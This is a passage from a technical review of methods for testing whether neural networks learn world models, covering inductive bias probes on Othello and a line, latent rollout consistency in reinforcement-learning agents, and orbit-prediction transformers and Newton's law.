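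Later work has used the taxi tests to compare training methods. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), Teoh, Tomar and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on six passes through the random walks instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of its routes with detours at 75% of turns. A transformer also trained to predict its own next internal state scored 0.71 and completed 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression from training a network to predict several moves at once. Some of the incoherence Vafa and colleagues found therefore came from how they trained the networks.

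### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests check whether a finished network treats equivalent routes alike in the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan instead test whether a network uses the state when it learns something new. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, examines only the network's answers, unlike probes that read its activations.

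The tester first gives every state a label, 0 or 1, by tossing a coin. The tester then fine-tunes the network, which means training it a little further, on a small sample $D$ of sequences and the labels of the states they lead to. The fine-tuned network $\hat m_D$ predicts labels for other sequences. The tester repeats this with new random labels, each time starting from the original network. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that sequence $x$ leads to, the two scores are:

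$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \;\big|\; \phi(X) = \phi(X')\big]$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(X) = \hat m_D(X') \;\big|\; \phi(X) \neq \phi(X')\big]$$

R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is high if sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is high if sequences that lead to different states often get different answers. Neither score measures accuracy. If the sample contains no example of a state, either answer for that state is acceptable as long as the network gives it consistently.

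Take a line of three positions, with a counter that starts at position 1 and can move left, move right or stay. A learner sees one labeled sequence for each position: "stay" for position 1, "right" for position 2 and "right, right" for position 3. The test uses six other sequences:

- "stay, stay" and "right, left", which end at position 1
- "right, stay" and "right, right, left", which end at position 2
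- "right, right, stay" and "right, stay, right", which end at position 3

Suppose the coin gives position 2 the label 1 and the other positions the label 0. A learner that tracks the position answers 1 for both sequences that end at position 2. A learner that only counts moves to the right also fits the three examples, but it treats "right, right, left" as ending at position 3 and answers 0, so it gives two different answers for the same position. The table averages over all eight ways to label the line and all pairs of test sequences.

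| What the learner does | Same position, same answer | Different positions, different answers | R-IB, rescaled | D-IB, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the position | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Counts only moves to the right | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Gives position 3 the label of position 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Always gives the same answer | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
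| Guesses afresh for each sequence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Even the perfect learner gives different positions different answers only half the time, because two random labels match half the time. The last two columns therefore rescale each score so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, as Vafa, Chang and their co-authors do in their results. Both scores are needed because, as the last two rows show, a learner can get a perfect score on either one without having learned anything about the line.

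### Results for the line and for Othello

The researchers trained five kinds of network to predict the next move, on a line of two to five positions and on Othello. Four of them (RNN, LSTM, Mamba and Mamba-2) carry a running summary from one move to the next, while a transformer has direct access to all earlier moves. For each test, they fine-tuned 100 copies of a network, each on 100 labeled sequences. They did the same with networks that started from random weights.

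In Othello, two randomly chosen games that reach the same board almost certainly contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could do well just by checking which moves had occurred. The researchers therefore chose a single board that 210 ten-move openings reach, and used only those openings and their shorter beginnings. This removes the shortcut, but the Othello scores then cover only a small part of the game.

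Each cell below gives the untrained score and then the score after pre-training, the original training on next moves.

| Network | Line of five, R-IB | Line of five, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.346 → 0.574 | 0.749 → 0.803 | 0.228 → 0.632 | 0.990 → 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.456 → 0.782 | 0.718 → 0.921 | 0.438 → 0.563 | 0.681 → 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.268 → 0.483 | 0.742 → 0.677 | 0.708 → 0.703 | 0.843 → 0.624 |
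| Mamba | 0.260 → 0.571 | 0.771 → 0.866 | 0.303 → 0.682 | 0.929 → 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244 → 0.617 | 0.785 → 0.864 | 0.468 → 0.653 | 0.896 → 0.694 |

A learner that always gives the same answer scores 1 and 0, and one that guesses scores 0 and 1, so a learner should be judged by how far the sum of its two scores exceeds 1. On the line, pre-training raised this sum for all five networks. The LSTM improved most, from 1.17 to 1.70, and the transformer had the lowest sum after pre-training, 1.16. This fits Teoh and colleagues' point that a transformer has no built-in pressure to compress its history, because it can always look up earlier moves.

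In Othello, the total rose for the RNN, the LSTM and Mamba, hardly changed for Mamba-2, and fell from 1.55 to 1.33 for the transformer. Pre-training on 20 million games made the transformer no better at giving the same board the same answer, and worse at telling different boards apart. Yet the pre-trained networks had clearly learned to play legally. For every network, the top move was legal about 90% of the time according to the paper's main text, and 99.2% to 99.9% of the time according to its appendix.

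MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* reports that the networks' ability declined quickly as the examples became more complex. Scores were high on the shortest lines and dropped as the researchers added positions. One possible reason is that on a line of three, the legal moves alone identify the position, since only the left end has no move left and only the right end has no move right. On a line of five, the three middle positions have the same legal moves.

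### Boards with the same legal moves

A network trained to predict legal moves may group states by which moves are legal. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests this by calculating D-IB separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. In Othello, the five pre-trained networks scored between 0.46 and 0.55 for different boards with the same legal moves, and between 0.61 and 0.80 for boards with different legal moves. For positions on the line, each network also scored lower when the pair had the same legal moves. The researchers also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Its boards often contained errors but still had exactly the right set of legal moves.

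This is good evidence of a tendency, but the grouping is far from complete, since a network that fully merged boards with the same legal moves would score 0 on them. States that share legal moves may also be similar in other ways. On the line of five, positions with the same legal moves are on average 1.3 steps apart, compared with 2.3 for other pairs, so a network that merely confused neighboring positions would show the same pattern.

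The taxi network helps separate these explanations. Beckmann and colleagues found that 91% of its intersection codes were closer to the average for intersections with the same legal turns than to any other group's average, and that distance on the map mattered less. But the network also had a faithful map. Because of this grouping, when the network mistook one intersection for another, the two often had the same legal turns, so its next move was still legal. A smaller version formed the groups first during training and learned to tell individual intersections apart later. A network can therefore group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed model of the world.

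### Whether fine-tuning reveals the model

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the scores depend on the training procedure as well as the original network. When the Othello transformer was fine-tuned on 10 labeled examples instead of 100, its R-IB was 0.86 and its D-IB was 0.36, close to the scores of a model that gives every input the same answer. With 500 examples, the scores were 0.58 and 0.85. The number of fine-tuning steps affected this network's scores much less.

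Vafa, Chang and their co-authors accept that the results depend on learning, because they want to measure learning. They define a foundation model as an algorithm that takes in a dataset and returns a prediction rule. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) supports this definition, arguing that a learner's inductive bias lies partly in which other states it can reach through learning. The definition answers the objection that fine-tuning contaminates the test, but it also means that a score can't be interpreted without knowing the training recipe. The comparison with untrained networks is the most reliable part of Vafa, Chang and their co-authors' results because both sets of networks use the same recipe, though they report it only for 100 examples. A network's original training also matters. *From Kepler to Newton* responds to the probe's finding on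 planetary orbits by showing that better built-in assumptions are the key to learning the right model.

Random labels are a more serious problem. Most questions people ask about a board have similar answers for similar boards. A learner biased toward such answers will lose points on D-IB even if it represents the board perfectly. In the general form of the probe, the tester can correct for this by restricting the labels to smooth functions of the state and comparing the network with an ideal learner that receives the true state. For Othello, however, the researchers allowed every possible labeling.

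They also tried three natural questions: which color has more discs, whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more discs along the edges. Pre-training helped all five networks with all three questions. It had given the transformer no benefit with random labels, but here it raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96% on the first question, from 86% to 97% on the second and from 97% to nearly 100% on the third. What the transformer had learned about Othello did carry over to new questions about the board, at least those one can answer by counting discs.

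The researchers reply that networks with better probe scores also did better on these questions. They divide R-IB by one minus D-IB and report that this ratio's correlations with performance range from 0.46 to 0.97, leaving out the signs. The three correlations with accuracy, recalculated from the scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, are almost exactly the published sizes, but all are negative (about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96), so networks with better ratios tended to do worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose ratio is about 23, while no other network's exceeds 5. These figures therefore don't show that the probe predicts success on natural questions.

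A network may also have a record of the state, like Othello-GPT's record of the board, that fine-tuning fails to pick up. The activations also carry other information, such as the order of the moves, and fine-tuning on only 100 randomly labeled examples could easily build on that instead. The researchers answer that many different descriptions of the state may be readable from a network, and that this doesn't show which of them the network uses. That is a fair objection to relying on a read-out alone, but it is weaker where edits have shown that the network uses the board to choose moves. The remaining disagreement is about whether a world model must also be available for new learning, which it must be for anyone who plans to adapt the network to new tasks.

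Finally, the tester has to choose the states. The researchers acknowledge this limitation: testers can use the probe to reject a proposed world model, but not to discover the one a network has. The probe does have an advantage over linear read-outs. It checks only whether two states are the same, so it doesn't matter whether a network encodes discs as black and white or as "mine" and "theirs".

The choice is harder in a hidden environment. The moves determine the state on the line and in Othello, but the sounds in the tiger problem leave both locations possible, so the tester would have to label beliefs instead. A network that kept only the count of left sounds minus right sounds and based its new answers on it could score perfectly on both measures. It could also learn a new threshold from a few examples if the payoffs changed. The count would no longer be enough if the tiger could switch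 doors, but the probe would not have revealed this weakness because it uses new questions about the old game.

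## Whether high reward shows that the dynamics were learned

An agent that earns a high reward has learned something useful about its environment, but the four views differ on what that is. If a model need only serve its own task, high reward is enough evidence. On the view that competence across many goals requires a model, reward counts only if the agent earns it on many long goals. Proponents of the other two views would instead examine the agent's activations or its answers to new questions. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) measured both reward and the accuracy of the learned dynamics in the same agents, and found that either can be high without the other.

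### Faithful latent models

A latent world model makes its predictions in an internal code instead of in images. An encoder turns the observations and actions so far into a latent state, and a dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$, let $f$ be the true transition function, and let $\hat f$ be the learned one. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call the model faithful if no two states share a latent state and if, for every state and action,

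$$\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$$

For the office robot, this means that driving one meter and encoding the new view gives the same latent state as encoding the old view and predicting the effect of driving one meter. Li and colleagues' diagram also compares two routes to the same result, but it doesn't include actions. The condition that different states must not share a latent state rules out a trivial solution, in which the encoder gives every state the same code and satisfies the equation because the code never changes.

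Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency (LRC) to measure how far a model departs from the equation. They give the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and let it predict $H$ steps ahead without further observations. They compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the real observations up to that step. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, 0% means no better than always guessing the average, and scores can be negative. A latent state that has lost information can be easy to predict, so they also train probes to read each state variable from the latent state.

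### Three models on three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of model. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations, while TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction. LeWorldModel (LeWM) learns only to predict its own next latent state, without rewards or reconstruction, and a separate planner uses it to pursue a goal. The tasks were to swing a pendulum upright (Pendulum), to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart (CartPole), and to bring the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Three to six numbers describe the state in each task. They trained every model on every task, both from those numbers and from images, with four random seeds each. They measured LRC on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task.

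The models trained on rewards often solved their tasks from images even though their rollouts were inaccurate after a few steps. In CartPole, the image-based rollouts of all three models diverged from the real trajectory within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds (the paper also gives this as 0.3 seconds). Probes usually recovered positions with an error of 0–7% and velocities with an error of 3–22%, where 100% is the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. Velocity is the hidden part of the state here because a single image shows where the pole is but not how fast it is moving.

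Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore trained some CartPole models on images and the true velocities. At test time, these models received the velocities only at the start of a rollout.

| CartPole model and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Velocity error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 2.3% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 1.2% | 878 |
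| LeWM, true state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 1.8% | 865 |
| LeWM, one image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 1.3% | 195 |

In the last two rows, TD-MPC2 solved the task with a model that was almost useless 30 steps ahead, while LeWM failed with a model that was still accurate at that point. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say LeWM failed because swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps. With the velocities, DreamerV3's score after 10 steps fell from 63.8% to 37.9%.

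The first three rows show that good control and accurate dynamics can also go together. LeWM with the true state as input solved CartPole with nearly perfect rollouts, so the claim in Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's summary that none of the models solves its task by faithfully modeling the dynamics is too strong. The evidence supports the narrower claim that we cannot tell from the reward which kind of model an agent has, since a reward of about 870 can occur with an LRC of 83% or 5%.

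Missing velocities are only part of the difficulty with images. In another experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed CartPole's five state variables through up to three layers of scrambling that lost no information. LeWM solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, but failed with two or three. A model can therefore fail to learn the dynamics because of how its observations encode the state, even when they contain all of it.

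### Failures that probes or reward can miss

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the learned model with the true CartPole simulator and damaged one part at a time to see which measure detects which fault. At each decision, their planner tried 50 random action sequences in the simulator and took the first action of the best sequence.

| What they damaged | Probe accuracy | LRC | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
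| Transitions | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Transitions, with scrambled observations | Perfect for nonlinear probes, poor for linear ones even without damage | Falls | Falls |
| Encoder | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

The probes did not detect the damaged transitions because they were applied only to the current state. The planner started again from a fresh observation at every decision, so the reward did not reveal the damage to the encoder. Suppose a thin rod one meter long is balancing on a hinge and the encoder's estimate of its angle is off by 1 degree. After 0.6 seconds of prediction, the error has grown to about 5 degrees. If a new observation arrives after 0.02 seconds, the error has grown by less than 1% by then.

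The damaged encoder also shows that a low LRC does not prove that a model learned the wrong dynamics, since the transitions in that case were exactly right and the score still collapsed. An agent with a good dynamics model could score badly because it starts each rollout from a slightly wrong state. This probably explains some of the poor scores from images, where the models' velocity estimates were inaccurate. It doesn't explain TD-MPC2's 5%, since that version started with the right velocities and its latent state encoded them well.

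### Whether the poor rollouts matter

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 do not need accurate long rollouts when they act. DreamerV3 picks each action with a policy network that takes the current latent state as input. TD-MPC2 searches a few steps ahead and relies on a learned value function beyond that. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that these policy and value networks may hold predictive information that makes up for errors in the dynamics model. If so, the agents may contain more information about their environment than LRC measures. But this also makes high reward weaker evidence that the dynamics were learned, because a policy that corrects its mistakes at every step can earn a high reward without an accurate long-term model.

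The test data are a more serious concern. The test episodes came from a random policy, and only LeWM had trained on episodes from that policy, which made up half of its training data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had learned from their own attempts, which would have become more skilled during training. The random policy was designed to cover a wide range of states, including fast movements that a skilled agent seldom makes, and the largest CartPole errors occurred at high speeds. He and colleagues found a similar pattern in MuZero, whose model was worst on action sequences that its policy was unlikely to choose. Unfamiliar states can't be the whole explanation, because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 predicted similar episodes well when they received the true state. But an image encoder may be less accurate on unfamiliar states, and measuring LRC on each agent's own episodes would show how much of the gap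 remains.

Defenders of the task-based view can also reject the definition of faithfulness, because it requires a model to keep every distinction between states. Min, Li and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the task-based view in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*. They had models predict the results of 300 action sequences from the same starting point, and split the prediction error into a part shared by all the sequences and a part that differed between them. If the office robot overestimates the time for every route by two minutes, its error is large but it still picks the fastest route. A ten-second error on the stairs alone could change its choice.

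Across four kinds of model and four tasks, the shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved the ranking of the alternatives more than correcting only the shared part, although it left more total error. A low LRC may therefore be due largely to errors that do not affect the choice of action. The shared part is not always harmless, however, because in a separate test of LeWM, correcting only that part improved the ranking more on two tasks.

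In these three tasks, however, requiring a model to keep the whole state is a modest demand. A controller that swings up a pole needs the pole's angle and speed and the cart's position and speed, which together are the entire state. The task-based view is more convincing about how accurate a model must be than about which variables it must keep, since a controller can tolerate large model errors at speeds the pole and cart rarely reach.

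### What accurate prediction does for control

*A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models that predict their own latent states, as LeWM does, a low training error limits planning regret. Regret is how far the chosen plan's chance of reaching the goal falls short of the best plan's. In deterministic environments, the limit is proportional to the number of steps and to the square root of the error, so keeping the same guarantee over ten times as many steps requires an error a hundred times smaller. Inferring accurate dynamics from high reward would require the converse, that good plans imply accurate prediction, which the paper does not prove.

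Even in the direction that the theorem covers, accuracy on recorded data is a poor guide to control. The theorem uses the error for the worst action, while developers usually report the average error over recorded behavior. Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026), in *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, trained a model on 750 episodes of people piloting a simulated lunar lander, including clean landings and crashes. In one training run, a planner using the model reached an average return of about 153 after 310 passes through the data. Its return collapsed after pass 380, while the model's prediction error on held-out recordings kept falling. Other runs with the same data and settings did not collapse, and none of the 108 measures they computed without running the planner reliably predicted which runs would collapse.

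Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained versions of LeWM in a simple two-room environment. The more accurate versions did better on nearby goals, but the least accurate did best on distant ones. Each result came from only one seed. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) attributes the failures on distant goals to the planner's objective, not to prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports that in 2020 Nathan Lambert and colleagues found correlations as low as 0.07 between a model's fit to the data and the reward it led to.

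The group behind the LRC experiments has since built a model that does have accurate rollouts. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) train a small network to predict how fast its latent state changes, and check its predictions over 10 to 40 steps instead of one. The network learns from random actions without rewards, and a planner then steers towards images of the goal. The table shows results from images, where the maximum reward on each task is 1,000.

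| Model | LRC after 1 second, average of three tasks | Pendulum reward | Reacher reward | CartPole reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

TD-MPC2 had the highest reward on Pendulum despite its low average LRC, and world2vec failed on CartPole despite its high one. LRC also needs a second measure. One variant of world2vec had an LRC of 89% on CartPole, but a probe could recover only 39% of the variation in the true state, so the model was predicting a code that had lost much of the state. In a more extreme case, Min and colleagues removed the part of LeWM's training that prevents this loss of information. Its prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but its success rate fell on every task.

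Reward is more informative about a model when the same agent also attempts the task without it. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with models that generate images or video of what an agent would see after an action. With the best model, an agent's success at identifying partly hidden objects rose from 50% to 65%. Models with better-looking video did not necessarily help more, and video quality mattered less than how well a model followed the agent's actions. Such a comparison shows that a model's predictions were useful, but not that they were accurate in general. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026) finds that current robot benchmarks do not fully make this comparison, because they either run only one kind of agent or score predictions without acting on them.

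### One reward function and many goals

These results do not contradict the theorem that an agent competent at enough long goals must encode its environment's transition probabilities. The DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 agents, which earned high rewards despite poor rollouts, do not meet its conditions, because each learned from a single reward function and could not be given a different kind of goal. LeWM's planner can pursue other goals, but Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested it only on the same three tasks. The theorem also concerns what an agent's policy encodes, whereas LRC tests the agent's dynamics model. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions and still score badly on LRC.

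The unreliable lift shows what a single reward function leaves open. Suppose that an observer wants to find the probabilities $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ that it stops at the second, third and fourth floors. The robot correctly values taking the lift at 5 for today's delivery, when the floors are worth 4, 5 and 6, and at 10 for tomorrow's errand, when they are worth 10, 0 and 10. The observer can then write:

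$$p_2+p_3+p_4=1, \qquad 4p_2+5p_3+6p_4=5, \qquad 10p_2+10p_4=10$$

A lift that always stops at the third floor and one that never does both satisfy the first two equations. The third equation leaves only one solution, in which the lift goes to the second or the fourth floor with equal probability.

Letcher and colleagues prove general results of this kind for agents that estimate values. If each action can lead to at most $N$ known states, $N-1$ goals are almost always enough to determine the probabilities, as two were for the lift. If the possible destinations are unknown, $2N-1$ goals are enough. In a finite environment without randomness, one reward function is almost always enough, because each state then has a different value and we can tell where an action leads from its value. This requires accurate estimates, and in the worst case it fails once the errors reach half the smallest gap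 between the values of any two states. In an environment with randomness, a single reward function can be insufficient to determine the dynamics, even for an observer who knows the exact values of every policy at every discount factor.

In practice, a few goals can be enough to recover an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues trained agents on Reacher with four target positions and recovered a very accurate model of the arm from the agents' value estimates, even though those estimates were rough. New policies trained only inside the recovered model could bring the joints to chosen speeds, a goal the original agents had never been given. Across networks of different sizes, agents with higher returns also had more accurate recovered models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. Part of that correlation may exist because larger networks are better at both. Among the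 single-reward agents, by contrast, return was a poor indicator of how accurate their dynamics models were.

Schmidt and colleagues report that the single-reward agents' models predicted poorly on every task except Reacher, the only one where the target changes from episode to episode. This fits the idea that varied goals lead to better models. But Reacher is also easier to predict than a swinging pole, because the arm stays still unless the agent moves it.

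High reward is good evidence that an agent learned the dynamics only if its goals depend on every part of the state that this claim covers. In CartPole, the agent would have to balance the pole, spin it at a given rate, and bring the cart to various positions at various speeds. Goals about speed are especially important for agents that learn from images, because a single image doesn't show speed. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that goals that refer only to observations need not reveal anything about the hidden dynamics.

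The goals would also have to prevent the agent from correcting itself. One way is to withhold new observations for about a second, so that the agent has to act on its own predictions. Another is to use a series of either-or goals, like those of Richens and colleagues, in which the agent's first action commits it to one option. These goals also require only the agent's choices, not the value estimates that Letcher and colleagues' method needs.

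It is unclear how many goals this would take for an agent that sees only images. Letcher and colleagues did not study hidden environments, and their agents on Reacher received the joint speeds directly.

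## What failure to transfer shows: the case of planetary orbits

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict its position. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his law also applied to problems unrelated to predicting orbits. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tests whether a network that has learned to predict planets' positions has also learned Newton's law. The solar system is a hidden environment because the network receives positions but must infer speeds and masses. The network failed the test, and researchers have since disagreed about what the failure means.

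### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and their co-authors simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, ignoring the planets' pull on one another. They recorded positions every week or every six months and sorted each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins, each with its own token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token in this data, which totaled 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

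The network was then fine-tuned on new tasks. In the inductive bias probe, the new labels were random linear functions of the Newtonian state (relative position, relative velocity and the two masses). The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. In a second test, it received 1% of the force vectors for the eight planets of our solar system and predicted the rest poorly.

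For a third test, they fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in thousands of two-body systems. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to five samples of its predictions. Newton's law has the form $F \propto m_1 m_2/r^2$, but the search returned five different formulas, such as $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them left out distance. The search found Newton's law every time when it was run on the predictions of an "oracle" that received the true state and averaged the answers for the two most similar labeled states.

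The five formulas are weaker evidence than they look. They don't show that the network used five laws, because the samples were random draws from one test set and a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions. The formulas are five poor descriptions of the same function. Symbolic regression is also sensitive to noise. Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, tested the same search program on simulated atmospheric motion. It recovered the equations almost perfectly from clean, varied data, but with 20% noise its scores fell to between 0.25 and 0.47 out of 1. The noise was in the measured states, which is probably harsher than noise in the forces. Still, a rough version of Newton's law could produce a nonsensical formula.

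The planet's mass is also a problem, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the path of a light planet around a heavy star hardly depends on it. If the Earth were ten times as heavy, it would follow nearly the same orbit and feel ten times the force. The planet's mass is one of the three quantities in the formula, and it can hardly be inferred from the positions, whereas the oracle received it directly. Vafa, Chang and their co-authors partly dealt with this by including two labeled points from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies visibly move and the ratio of the masses can be inferred from the sizes of their orbits. The search then returned $m_1/e^{r}$, which is still wrong, so the difficulty of inferring the mass can't be the whole explanation.

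The force vectors for our solar system avoid the problem of mass, because the researchers rescaled the forces in each orbit so that the largest had length 1. For a nearly circular orbit like the Earth's, the right answer is then an arrow of almost constant length that points at the sun. A model can predict that arrow from the positions of the planet and the sun, without using the law of gravity. Failure on this test therefore suggests a problem with geometry at least as much as a failure to learn Newton's law.

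### How the input format and the context length matter

The original network represents each coordinate bin as a token, which is only a label, so before training, neighboring bins are no more related than distant ones. The network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn, Surya Ganguli and Andreas Tolias found that it learned this imperfectly. The best linear readout of a bin's coordinate from its learned code had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points.

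In their experiments on simple waves, using fewer bins was the most effective remedy. Their fitted formula implies that doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. But they measured the original network's map only in the codes at its input. Later layers must have made up for much of the damage, or the network could hardly have predicted positions so well. The poor map may make force harder to learn from a few labels, but it doesn't show that the network had no usable record of distance.

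Liu, Sanborn and their co-authors then trained new networks on continuous coordinates, which need no map. But when these networks predicted an orbit from their own earlier predictions, small errors grew until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the networks to tolerate such errors. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates worked better than tokens at every dataset size tested.

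Finally, they varied how many past positions the network could use, and probed its activations for the force and for the ellipse's shape and orientation.

| Past positions available | $R^2$ for force | $R^2$ for the ellipse | Long-range predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | Worse |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | Better |

They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. It makes sense that the Keplerian network predicts better over long periods. In their simulation, steps are 0.2 time units apart, and a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has a speed of 1. If two successive positions are each wrong by 0.01 in opposite directions, the speed calculated from them is wrong by 0.1, or 10%. Fitting a curve through 100 positions averages out most of this error.

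The Keplerian network has a valid model, since every orbit in the data is an ellipse. Whether it passes a transfer test depends on the new task. Suppose the task is to give each planet's greatest distance from its star. For an ellipse whose longest diameter is $2a$ and whose eccentricity, or elongation, is $e$, the answer is $a(1+e)$. A network that encodes the ellipse can find this distance with little further computation, while one that computes only the current force would have to simulate the orbit for up to half a revolution.

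The inductive bias probe for orbits also favours one description of the state. Unlike the Othello version, it is sensitive to how a network encodes the state, because its labels are linear in position, velocity and mass. A network that stores the state as an ellipse and the planet's place on it would need a complicated formula to convert it, and could score badly despite having the same information.

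The two models would make different predictions if something changed the planet's orbit. After a push from a rocket, for example, the planet's last two positions would still determine its new path, but most of its last 100 would lie on the old ellipse. Liu, Sanborn and their co-authors expect the Newtonian kind of model to work better in unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

Observations can also leave the law itself undetermined. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity with a spring-like pull that grows with distance. If the two are equally strong at radius 1, an object circling at that radius moves identically under both, so no amount of data about the circle can distinguish them. Releasing the object from rest at radius 2 would distinguish them, because it then accelerates at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring. Gallo and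 colleagues found a similar problem in practice, where a fitted equation with none of the true terms predicted new data perfectly on two of five trajectories with little variation. This doesn't explain the original network's failure, because its training data included elongated orbits that cover a range of distances. But it does make our solar system, where most orbits are nearly circular, a poor source of examples for learning how force varies with distance.

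### Whether the force was bound to appear

Liu, Sanborn and their co-authors did not repeat the original transfer test. They never fine-tuned their new networks to predict force, and their simulation was simpler, with one star of fixed mass at the origin. Their evidence for a Newtonian model is that a linear probe can read the force from the two-step network. There is reason to suspect that a probe could do the same with almost any good two-step predictor.

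For a planet of unit mass, force equals acceleration, and acceleration is approximately a weighted sum of three successive positions:

$$\vec F_n \approx \frac{\vec r_{n+1} - 2\,\vec r_n + \vec r_{n-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

The two-step network receives $\vec r_n$ and $\vec r_{n-1}$ and outputs $\vec r_{n+1}$. If some layer holds all three, a linear probe can recover something close to the force as a weighted sum of them, however the network arrived at its prediction. Li and colleagues' conditions for a learned and emergent world model exclude quantities that can be read from the input alone or the output alone, but they don't exclude this one, because computing it requires both.

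The sum comes closer for some orbits than for others. The next table shows the formula's results for the settings that Liu, Sanborn and their co-authors used.

| Orbit | Where on the orbit | Share of the true force that the sum gives |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, $a = 2$ | Anywhere | 100% |
| Circle, $a = 0.5$ | Anywhere | 97% |
| Ellipse, $a = 1$, $e = 0.8$ | Closest to the star | 52% |
| Ellipse, $a = 0.5$, $e = 0.8$ | Closest to the star | 19% |

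The weighted sum of positions is an average of the force over two time steps. On the first ellipse, the planet swings about 99 degrees around the star in a single step at close approach, so the average is far below the peak force. Close approaches produce the strongest forces and much of the variation in force across the dataset, so the weighted sum couldn't reach an $R^2$ of 0.999 over the full range of orbits. The suspicion is right for gentle orbits, but the two-step network must encode something more than this sum for the sharp ones.

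The probe may still have found something less than a law of force. With the star's mass fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position. If a layer has many units that each respond to position in a different nonlinear way, a linear probe could fit almost any smooth function of position, including the force. The reported score is also the best across all layers. Probing an untrained network of the same design would show how much of the score doesn't depend on training, and editing the encoded force would show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

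However, the probe result may add little to what the network's predictions already show. Two exact positions determine the whole state in this simulation, so a network that predicts the third accurately is already a good transition model for the orbits it was tested on. The probe result also doesn't establish that the network could use the force for a new task, which was the original question.

### Reading the force without retraining

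In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) reran the original experiment and blamed the fine-tuning for the failure to transfer. They trained a transformer of the same size on orbits and compared several ways of recovering the force from it, using 50 test sets with settings, such as the star's mass, outside the range of the original training.

| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
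|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
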